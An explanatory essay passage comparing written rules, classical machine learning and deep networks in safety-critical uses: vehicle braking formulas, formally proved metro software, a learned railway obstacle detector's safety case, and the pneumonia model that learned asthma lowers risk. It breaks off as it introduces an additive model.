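# Decision rules in deep learning and classical machine learning, and their use in safety-critical systems

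## Three ways a machine gets its decision rule

A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a system applies, whether or not anyone can state it in words. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines it as a function that maps an observation to an appropriate action. A thermostat has a decision rule (heat below 19 °C), and so does software that stops a train, estimates a patient's risk of dying or detects pedestrians in camera images. When a wrong output can injure or kill someone, an authority usually has to approve the system before anyone may use it, and the evidence the authority can ask for depends a good deal on how the system got its rule.

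A hand-specified rule is one that people write themselves, as a requirement, a formula or code. In classical machine learning, people choose the form of the rule, such as a decision tree, a rule list or a linear model, and an algorithm fills in the details from examples. In deep learning, the rule forms during training inside a deep network, which is a model with many layers. With hand-specified rules and classical methods, people usually also choose the features, which are quantities computed from the raw input, such as speed or blood pressure. A deep network learns its features from the data, together with the rule.

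One problem is small enough to solve in all three ways: when must a vehicle brake for a stationary obstacle ahead?

### The written rule

Call the speed v, in metres per second, and the distance to the obstacle d, in metres. Brakes take a moment to act, and during that delay t the vehicle covers v·t metres. It then slows at a steady rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a) metres. So the vehicle must brake when

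d < v²/(2a) + v·t

With a = 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and t = 0.5 s, the threshold is about 13 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 43 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s.

Regulators write rules of just this kind. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input. It sets conditions for type approval, an authority's certificate that a type of vehicle or component meets the regulations. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed, provided the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Multiply through by v and this is the braking formula again, with t = 0.35 s. (Strictly, it is a duty and not a trigger. The manufacturer decides how the car meets it, and could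 do so with a rule of any origin.)

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, divides the delay into 0.1 s to start braking and 0.3 s to reach full deceleration. For cut-ins, it also assumes gentler braking if passengers are standing or unbelted, at 2.4 m/s² instead of 6. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, this raises the time to collision above which the vehicle must avoid a crash from 1.64 to 3.63 seconds. A reader can trace the increase to the lower braking figure and guess that the figure was chosen because harder braking would throw people off their feet.

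A moving car ahead needs a longer formula. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) supplies one, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car goes on accelerating throughout its response time ρ, and only then brakes, at some guaranteed minimum rate. The safe distance is

v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + a_accel·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

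or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min its guaranteed braking and b_max the front car's hardest braking. Set v_f and a_accel to zero and the simple rule returns. For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the answer is 22 metres, about half what a stationary obstacle demands.

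Because the rule is a formula, mathematicians can reason about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) stated the safe distances as theorems, one for cars travelling in the same direction and another for cars approaching head-on in one lane, and formally verified them. The result holds for every combination of speeds the model allows, which test driving could not establish.

### The rule as a decision tree

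Now suppose that nobody has the formula, only several thousand recorded moments at speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. Each has a speed, a distance and a label of "brake" or "don't brake", and the labels happen to follow the written rule exactly.

A decision tree compares one feature with one threshold at each branching point, and the fitting algorithm picks the thresholds that best separate the two labels. On a graph of speed against distance, a comparison such as "is the speed at least 25 m/s?" is a straight line parallel to one axis. However many of these lines the tree combines, the resulting boundary is stepped like a staircase and can only approximate a curve.

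A decision tree could divide the speeds into six bands, each 5 m/s wide, with one distance threshold per band. If the examples are evenly spread, the thresholds that misclassify the fewest are about 2, 8, 19, 34, 53 and 77 metres. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, such as "if the speed is at least 25 m/s and the distance is under 77 metres, brake". The tree has twelve end points, or leaves, and each case reaches exactly one. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* lists trees, rules and linear models as the few kinds of model that researchers recognise as interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how the model reaches each output.

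This tree is easy to follow but rather inaccurate. It brakes 12 metres too early at 25 m/s and, worse, 13 metres too late at 30 m/s. Narrower bands shrink the error roughly in proportion but add more rules to read.

The features matter as much as the method. If a linear model is given the time to collision (d divided by v) instead of the distance, the written rule becomes "time to collision below v/12 + 0.5", whose boundary is a straight line. The model could recover this boundary exactly, and an engineer could read the braking rate from its slope and the delay from its intercept. But someone has to know beforehand to use time to collision as a feature.

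### The rule inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The results become the inputs of the next layer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, describe the whole network as a chain of these steps, each a linear transformation followed by a nonlinear one. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

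Four units are enough for a passable braking rule. These weights are set by hand, to keep the arithmetic visible:

- h₁ = max(0, v)
- h₂ = max(0, v − 10)
- h₃ = max(0, v − 20)
- h₄ = max(0, d)
- score = 1.33·h₁ + 1.67·h₂ + 1.67·h₃ − h₄, and the vehicle brakes if the score is above zero

At 25 m/s with an obstacle 60 metres away, the four units output 25, 15, 5 and 60. The score is about 6.7, so the vehicle brakes. Below 10 m/s, only h₁ responds to speed, and the threshold distance rises by 1.33 metres for each extra metre per second. h₂ switches on at 10 m/s and h₃ at 20 m/s, and each makes the line steeper. The boundary is therefore three joined straight pieces, and it stays within about 2 metres of the written curve up to 30 m/s.

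| Speed (m/s) | Written rule (m) | Tree (m) | Small network (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 19 | 13 |
| 15 | 26 | 34 | 28 |
| 20 | 43 | 53 | 43 |
| 25 | 65 | 77 | 67 |
| 30 | 90 | 77 | 90 |
| 40 (outside the examples) | 153 | 77 | 137 |

The bottom row concerns generalisation, a model's performance on inputs that were not in its training data. The formula is still correct at 40 m/s because it describes the physics. The tree's last step continues flat, and the network's last line continues straight while the true curve bends away above it.

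In practice, a computer sets the weights during training by gradient descent, starting from random values. It runs an example through the network and measures how wrong the output was with a formula called the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

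Suppose that at one training step the weight on h₃ is 1.0 instead of 1.67, and the example is a car at 25 m/s, 64 metres from an obstacle, labelled "brake". The score is −0.67, so the network gets it wrong. A standard loss converts that score into a 34 per cent probability of braking, when the correct value is 100. The shortfall, 0.66, times the unit's output, 5, is 3.3. Multiplying this by a step size of 0.01 gives the change in the weight, which rises from 1.0 to 1.033. If the other weights stay fixed, the score rises to −0.50. An example at 12 m/s would not have changed this weight, because h₃ is zero at that speed.

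Training also moves the points where the lines bend, which changes the functions that the network combines. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) contrasts this with older methods, which combine a fixed set of functions and adjust only their proportions.

Every ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the number of pieces as the smallest number of connected regions on each of which the function is linear (plus a constant), and proves that fitting a curved function accurately takes many of them. Deep networks can produce many pieces with few units. For example, two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 over the second half. Stacking ten such pairs in successive layers produces 1,024 pieces with twenty units,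 while a single layer of twenty units with one input produces at most 21. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) developed the general theory of this exponential advantage.

That is only an upper limit, and real networks seem to fall well below it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* reports that randomly initialised deep networks have on average far fewer pieces than the maximum, and *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the known bound on the average depends on the number of units, regardless of whether they form a deep network or a wide one. The 2022 paper also remarks that a deep network specifies its regions only indirectly, which matters more for reading the rule. A reader has to work out the network's boundaries from all the weights together, whereas a tree lists its thresholds explicitly.

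### When the input is a camera image

So far, the inputs have been two numbers, speed and distance. A two-megapixel colour camera delivers about six million numbers per frame, none of which is the distance to the obstacle. The same parked lorry at the same 40 metres produces very different pixels at noon, at dusk and in rain, and no one can write down the function from those pixels to "lorry, 40 metres". A readable form doesn't help much here either, because a tree fitted to raw pixels would contain comparisons like "is the red value of pixel 40,312 above 128?", which are easy to follow but uninformative.

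A deep network avoids this by learning features from labelled images, using the same gradient descent as before but far more weights. The training examples then determine much of the behaviour that a written specification used to define. If they include few lorries parked across the road, no document records that gap.

The learned features can also be fragile in ways that a distance in metres is not. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard image of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel is changed. They call the example arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

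Engineers can combine the two, using a network to estimate the distance and a written rule to decide whether to brake. The proof of the written rule still holds, but it applies to d, which is now the network's estimate. At 20 m/s, the rule triggers braking when d is below 43 metres. If the obstacle is 40 metres away but the network estimates 50, the car does not brake, even though the rule works as proved.

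### What certification rests on

Certification starts from requirements, which state what a system must do. A requirement for the braking function might be that the vehicle stops before a stationary obstacle from any speed up to 30 m/s on a dry road. Traceability is the documented link, in both directions, between each requirement and the code that meets it. In the written rule, a reviewer can trace the 0.5 to a measured brake delay and the 6 to an assumption about tyres and road, and can challenge either.

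A trained weight has no such link to a requirement that explains its value. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, attributes this to the fact that a learned function's "source code" is its training process and weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. It quotes a report for Europe's aviation regulator in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also treats the outputs as non-deterministic, which overstates the problem, because a network with fixed weights, run the same way, always gives the same output for the same input, much as the braking formula does.

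Testing means running the system on chosen cases and checking the results. It finds only the faults that those cases expose. Testing the small network only at 10, 20 and 30 m/s would show near-perfect agreement with the written rule but miss the 2-metre discrepancies at speeds in between. Testing also becomes impractical for rare events. The European Commission's regulation gives an indicative target for automated vehicles of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing by driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet meets this target would take some 30 million hours without a death.

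Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. Kwiatkowska and Zhang express this as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For the braking function, the precondition could be that the speed is between 0 and 30 m/s, and the postcondition that the vehicle brakes whenever the written rule would. The hand-set network passes if exact fractions replace its rounded weights. Each of its straight pieces joins two points on the written rule's curve, and because the curve bends upwards, the pieces are never below it. The tree fails because it does not brake at 30 m/s and 80 metres, though the written rule would. A trained network would probably fail too, since training tends to leave errors on both sides of the curve.

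Larger networks need automated methods, but verifying such properties is NP-complete, a result that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes from earlier work by Katz and colleagues. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Here, a solution is an input that violates the property. Running the network on that input is quick, but finding it may require searching many combinations of ReLU units, each of which can be on or off. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. This is the worst case, and practical tools avoid searching most of the combinations.

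With images, even stating the property is difficult, because nobody can write "every picture that contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Researchers often prove local robustness instead, meaning that no image within a small fixed distance of a given image gets a different label. This is useful, but each proof covers only images close to one picture.

For a road vehicle, the stated range of inputs corresponds to the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The Commission's definition includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. If the braking system's ODD ends at 30 m/s, poor performance at 40 m/s does not breach the requirement, as long as something prevents the vehicle from driving that fast with the system on.

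A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN's vehicle standards forum built its first global rules for driverless vehicles around safety cases and adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written while the rules were still a draft, describes a case made of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the rules prescribe no fixed test procedure. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer can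 argue that its system meets this standard without tracing any of the system's weights to a requirement.

### Readable, provable, right

People discussing machine decisions often conflate three questions: whether a person can read the rule, whether anyone can prove that it meets a given property, and whether it is the right rule. In the braking example, these questions have different answers.

Classical methods don't always produce more readable rules than deep learning does. A random forest is a classical method that fits many trees to different random samples of the data and lets them vote. A thousand twelve-leaf braking trees would put their steps in slightly different places, and the vote would smooth the steps into something closer to the true curve. Each tree is readable on its own, but to follow one of the forest's decisions, a person would have to trace a thousand paths. The four-unit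 network is quite easy to read. Secrecy can also make a model unreadable. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies "black box" both to models too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary models, however simple.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for such decisions, rather than build black boxes and explain them afterward. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. The case is strong when the inputs are already meaningful, like speed or a patient's age. It is harder to make when the input is six million pixels, although Rudin includes computer vision among the possible applications of interpretable models.

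It is possible to prove that a network has a property without interpreting the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a small network with two outputs and the property that output one is never less than output two, for all inputs between −1 and 1. Their method pushes upper and lower bounds through the layers, but this network is simple enough to check directly. Output one comes straight from a ReLU, so it can't be negative. Output two is minus twice that same quantity, minus the output of another ReLU, so it can't be positive. The property therefore holds for every possible input, and we can prove this without learning what the network is for.

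The written braking rule is readable, and theorems support a more general version of it, but it is wrong on a wet road where the tyres can manage only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 77 metres, but the rule doesn't brake until 43 metres remain. No proof about the formula would reveal this error, because the proof assumes a = 6 m/s². Someone who knows about wet roads has to recognise that this value is too high, and they can at least check it because the written rule states it explicitly.

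## Proved rules and learned obstacle detection in driverless trains

Line 14 of the Paris metro, also known as Météor, opened in 1998 without drivers. RATP, the city's transport operator, had already checked train software mathematically. In the 1980s, its engineers wrote a formal specification of SACEM, the control system for a busy suburban line, after the code had been written. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, counts about 20 unsafe scenarios that the engineers found this way and corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989. For line 14, they wrote the specification first. They used the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract statement of what the software must do and turn it into code in small steps, proving each step correct.

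### From a specification to code

A toy version shows how this works. Divide the track into numbered sections, and let pos(t) be the section that train t occupies. An invariant is a condition that must always hold, and here it is that two trains never occupy the same section:

for all trains t and u, if t ≠ u, then pos(t) ≠ pos(u)

(Real trains straddle boundaries, so a realistic model gives each train a set of sections and requires that the sets never overlap.)

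The abstract program has one operation, which lets train t move into section pos(t) + 1 if that section is empty. From this, the B tools generate a proof obligation, a formula that someone has to prove. The formula is that if the invariant holds before the move, it also holds afterwards. It does, because t entered an empty section and the other trains have not moved. If the engineer left out the condition that the section is empty, a train in section 4 could join another in section 5. The proof would then fail, and the engineer would discover the mistake before any code exists.

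The next step, a refinement, replaces pos with a yes-or-no value busy(s) for each section, which is closer to what a computer stores. To move a train from s to s + 1, the program checks that busy(s + 1) is "no", changes it to "yes", and changes busy(s) to "no". A linking condition connects the two versions by requiring that busy(s) is "yes" exactly when some train is in section s. Developers must then prove that every move in the detailed program matches a permitted move in the abstract one and preserves the linking condition. Changing busy(s) to "no" is correct only if no other train was in section s, which the invariant guarantees. Refinement continues until a tool can translate the result directly into the programming language Ada.

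Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, reported about 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations for line 14. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada, perhaps because that count covers more of the system. Later testing found no errors in the software developed with B. In another B project, software proved 83 per cent of the 23,000 obligations automatically, and people had to guide the rest. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* credits the method with more than 25 years of reliable service, though CLEARSY sells the B tools and has an interest in saying so.

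As with the braking rule, the proof holds only if the inputs are right. On line 14, engineers could keep their assumptions about the inputs few and check them separately. The track is closed, with screen doors along the platforms, so the software can assume that only trains are on it. The software's inputs are values such as speed, position and whether a section is occupied, and formulas in those values define the dangerous states.

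### "A person on the line" has no formula

*Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes an attempt to automate the job of watching the track on regional trains, which run past level crossings, embankments and gardens. The safe.trAIn project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and brought Siemens together with research institutes, standards bodies and independent assessors.

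The German rule for drivers requires them to watch the line for irregularities that could endanger the train. A driver knows roughly what that means, but an engineer can't code it. The project specified what it could, setting how far away the system must detect an object of a given size and brightness and dividing the space ahead into three zones. The system monitors objects in the outer zone, prepares to act if one enters the warning zone, and reacts immediately to anything in the danger zone around the train's path. The danger-zone rule is a written rule much like the invariant on line 14, but it applies to objects, and the sensors deliver only pixels and points.

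In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They attribute this gap to the unspecified parameters of trained networks and to an open world too varied to describe in enough detail.

Braking for any solid object in the train's path helps, because lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) can check for such objects by geometry alone, without recognizing people. The safe.trAIn project included a detector that used no machine learning. But a train that brakes hard for every plastic bag would be unusable, so the project also provided for lists, set by the operator, of objects that do and don't require a reaction. To apply those lists, the system has to tell the objects apart. It also has to detect a child beside the track before the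 child steps onto it.

The project defined "person" by example. Annotators label the people in a set of images, and the system must find a required percentage of those people. The percentage it finds is easy to calculate, but it measures performance only on the chosen images, and someone still has to argue that those images represent conditions on the railway.

### The detector and its target

The obstacle detector in *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) combines several methods. Learned networks detect people and large obstacles, another network finds the track in camera images, and a conventional detector runs alongside them. Satellite positioning and a digital map locate the train. The track network labels each pixel as rail or not rail. Engineers score it by dividing the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels mark as rail by the number that either marks. If the human labels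 mark 1,000 pixels as rail and the network marks 900 of those plus 100 others, the score is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

A fusion stage then merges the detections. It is built around a Kalman filter, a standard formula that updates an estimate of each object's position with every new measurement, giving more weight to more certain measurements.

The safety target was a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may miss at most one in a hundred hazardous obstacles. The probability of failure on demand equals 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. The project chose this measure over failures per hour because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

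European rules allow a comparison with an existing system, in this case the human driver, and the project used a 1993 estimate by Hinzen that drivers fail about 1 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence for such an important number. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) notes a lack of published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles and adds 711 from controlled experiments, which recorded reaction time and distance to the obstacle at different speeds, obstacle sizes and colour contrasts.

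Meller and colleagues equate the target with safety integrity level (SIL) 2. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For rarely used functions, SIL 2 means a probability of between 0.1 and 1 per cent that the function fails when needed, so the target is at the lenient end of that range.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 independent encounters with obstacles and no misses. A single train has less than one such encounter a year, so it would need more than 300 years to collect them. The project therefore relied heavily on simulation and recorded data.

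Redundancy is another way to reach a low failure rate. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of obstacles and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of obstacles are missed by both. If fog blinds both at once, the combined rate can be close to 10 per cent. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analysed a design for slow freight trains with three independent modules, each with two channels, feeding a voter. They concluded that such a system could deserve high confidence despite realistic machine-learning errors. Much depends on whether the errors are independent, which safe.trAIn tried to achieve by using different sensors and algorithms.

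### A safety case made of judgements

The project's safety case uses five kinds of evidence: the development process, redundancy, testing, monitoring in operation, and some understanding of why the detector produces its outputs. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes how the institute's researchers arranged the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence.

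Many of the smaller claims came from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels or unreliable behaviour in rare situations. For each relevant concern, the team set verifiable requirements and chose measurements or reviews to check them. For instance, "lack of robustness" is too vague to measure, but performance in fog or heavy rain can be measured.

The diagram resembles a chain of refinements, but its links are weaker than those in B, where a machine checks every step. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) acknowledge that experts must set the thresholds by judgement, because the effect of a given concern on the safety of the whole train may be impossible to determine.

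Attempts to understand the networks also gave mixed results. One test checked whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle" and "human on rail". Both concepts influenced its "obstacle" category, but their scores were identical, which Zeller interpreted as a sign that the network was responding to context the two share. If that context is the track around the object, the network might do well on test images for the wrong reason.

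Zeller and Schnitzer list four concerns that the project could not show it had dealt with:

- **Synthetic data:** nobody could demonstrate that results from artificial images carry over to real ones.
- **Rare situations:** the team lacked a reliable way to find them within the operational design domain, or to recognise in service that the train had met one.
- **Uncertainty:** the project did not address whether the system reliably knows when its own output is doubtful.
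- **Data drift:** methods exist for noticing that conditions on the line have changed since training, but the team had not applied them to this case.

The first two matter most, because the project needed simulation precisely for the encounters that real trains rarely have.

The safe.trAIn project never aimed to produce a complete safety case, and its detector would not have supported one. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the assessment by one of the project's independent inspectors, the system did not reach its required detection range of 600 metres. Range matters because a train slowing at 1 m/s² from 120 km/h travels about 560 metres before it stops, even if it brakes without delay. A person 600 metres away is only about six pixels tall in a camera image whose 1,080 rows cover 30 degrees.

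TÜV NORD considered the approach suitable in principle but less mature than the process for conventional software. The project had also not examined whether its training tools were fit for purpose. This is a serious omission because those tools produce the detector's behaviour, and a fault in them is hard to spot in the result. Röhrig and Walter, who assessed the project for TÜV Rheinland, concluded in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025) that detection in the tests was too poor for the intended use.

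### What the software standards allow

For years, the European standard for railway software was EN 50128. Its only entry on artificial intelligence was for fault correction, a use it did not recommend at any SIL. IEC 61508 has a similar entry but advises against this use only from SIL 2 upward. Neither standard explains how to develop or check a learned function.

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. The new standard, published by Europe's electrotechnical standards body as *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2023), marks "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer may still use such a technique but must document the reasons, which an independent assessor may accept.

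The standard's other requirements are harder to avoid. It lists combinations of checks that an assessor must accept if the developer has applied them correctly. Only one of the two combinations for SIL 3 and 4 includes formal proof, so a developer can choose the other, which uses static analysis (examining code without running it). But every combination, at every SIL, includes measuring how much of the code the tests cover. CENELEC's annex on machine learning explains that nobody can know this coverage for trained software, because its structure cannot be analysed. A learned detector therefore cannot use any of the listed combinations to gain acceptance, even at SIL 2, the level safe.trAIn was aiming for.

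The annex lists three other unsolved problems: showing that the training data are complete enough, checking that the software has learned the right function, and handling small changes to an image that alter the result. Its claim that trained software can't be analysed is too broad, since researchers have proved properties of some networks with a few numerical inputs. But the claim is fair for a camera-based detector.

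A planned amendment won't remove these obstacles. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft open for comment until 26 June 2026, adds guidance on AI tools used in software development, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The working group had earlier planned to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical (CENELEC, 2026).

More general guidance is also incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, describes risks and methods for AI in safety functions. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to include requirements, and ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The part containing worked examples, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

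### Driverless trials on the main line

Meanwhile, engineers have run driverless trains under easier conditions. In 2026, the AutomatedTrain project sent a Siemens Mireo from a depot to its starting station with no driver, and the train detected and reacted to obstacles on the way. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* presents this as proof that full automation is technically feasible on an open rail network. GoA4 is the highest grade of automation, with no staff on board.

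The project had planned the demonstration for Siemens's test centre at Wegberg-Wildenrath, and its conditions were much narrower than those of a regional service. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme, limited the trips to empty trains at no more than 40 km/h, under a signalling system that already keeps trains apart. At that speed, a train braking at 1 m/s² stops in 62 metres, about a ninth of the distance it needs from 120 km/h. An obstacle 100 metres away is also far easier to see than one at 600. The result is progress on depot runs, but it gives little evidence of whether a detector could meet the target safe.trAIn set.

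A newer project, RemODtrAIn, keeps a person in control. Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) reports that the project's partners are developing remote control for trains in depots, with learned obstacle detection as a support system.

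## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the 1990s, a group of American doctors and computer scientists tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 features for each patient, including age, blood pressure, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

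The eight methods included logistic regression (a linear model that uses a fixed formula to turn a weighted sum into a probability), a program that learned if-then rules, and a small neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. To compare them, the researchers took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. For every model, under 1.5 per cent of the safest 30 per cent had died. For any share of patients from 10 to 60 per cent, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

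The neural networks were the most accurate models, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which Caruana, a member of the team, co-wrote two decades later. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. On a second dataset, the network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

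The second result probably overstates the network's advantage. The figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients and predicted severe complications and intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Its logistic regression scored 0.774 when fitted to 1,601 patients but 0.828 when fitted to 1,200 of them. Cooper and colleagues suspected that the method of choosing features had worsened the model fitted to the larger group. Learned if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

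On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program and prints two of its rules, but not this one, so the source for it here is the account by Caruana and colleagues. They explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

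The pattern was real, but it was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the system is used. All the patients in the main dataset had been in hospital, whereas the model was meant to help decide who needed to go there. Cooper and colleagues stated in their 1997 paper that this required an assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Testing couldn't reveal the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. The team also couldn't run the ideal experiment, because it would have meant sending some seriously ill patients home at random.

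The team could have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without the asthma feature, but rejected it because nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and that the network might then have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the team could see the negative weight in that model and change it to zero or a positive number. The team chose readable models and accepted the lower accuracy.

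### How a learning method arrives at the rule

For example, suppose 1,000 patients had pneumonia. Of the 100 with asthma, 5 died, and of the 900 without asthma, 99 died.

Decision-tree algorithms often use Gini impurity to find the question that best separates deaths from survivals. For two outcomes, a group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group who died. It is zero if everyone in the group had the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half died.

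- All 1,000 patients: p = 0.104, so the impurity is 2 × 0.104 × 0.896 = 0.1864
- With asthma: p = 0.05, so the impurity is 0.0950
- Without asthma: p = 0.11, so the impurity is 0.1958
- Average after the split, weighted by group size: 0.1 × 0.0950 + 0.9 × 0.1958 = 0.1857

The split lowers the impurity by only about 0.0006, and the algorithm would first choose any question that lowered it more. Suppose that 80 of the 500 older patients died but only 24 of the 500 younger ones. Splitting by age would then lower the impurity by 0.0063, about ten times as much. The algorithm could still split by asthma further down the tree, and the asthma branch would then show a lower death rate. The calculation doesn't include treatment. If asthmatics had received ordinary care and 20 of them had died, the same formula would have produced an asthma branch with a higher death rate.

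Most patients in both groups survived, so a tree that outputs only the likelier outcome would predict survival for everyone. To get a useful rule for sending people home, Ambrosino and colleagues weighted the two kinds of error differently. Suppose the penalty for a death among patients labelled "low risk" is c times the penalty for a survivor labelled "high risk". In the invented data, labelling the asthmatics low risk gives a total penalty of 5c, and labelling them high risk gives 95, so "low risk" has the lower penalty if c is below 19. For everyone else, the penalties are 99c and 801, so "low risk" has the lower penalty only if c is below about 8. With c at 10, the rule with the lowest total penalty is to send the asthmatics home and admit everyone else.

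In the real study, the clinicians wanted 99 per cent of the patients labelled low risk to survive. At c = 30, the program labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 15 of them had died. Its labels were right for 45 per cent of all patients, because it labelled many survivors high risk. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, it was right for 90 per cent, but 422 of the patients it labelled low risk had died.

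A rule list puts if-then rules in a fixed order and applies the first one that matches. For pneumonia, a short list might be:

1. If systolic blood pressure is below 60, high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has asthma, low risk.
3. Otherwise, if the patient is under 23, low risk.
4. Otherwise, high risk.

The first rule classifies an asthmatic with a blood pressure of 55 as high risk, so the second is never applied. A person therefore has to keep the earlier rules in mind to read any rule correctly.

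Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the rule list that minimises the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least one case in a hundred. If both kinds of error count equally, CORELS would leave asthma out of a list for the invented patients, because a separate rule for asthmatics would change no predictions. Whether a pattern in the data becomes a rule therefore depends partly on what the algorithm minimises.

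### An asthma term that doctors can edit

The 2015 paper returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

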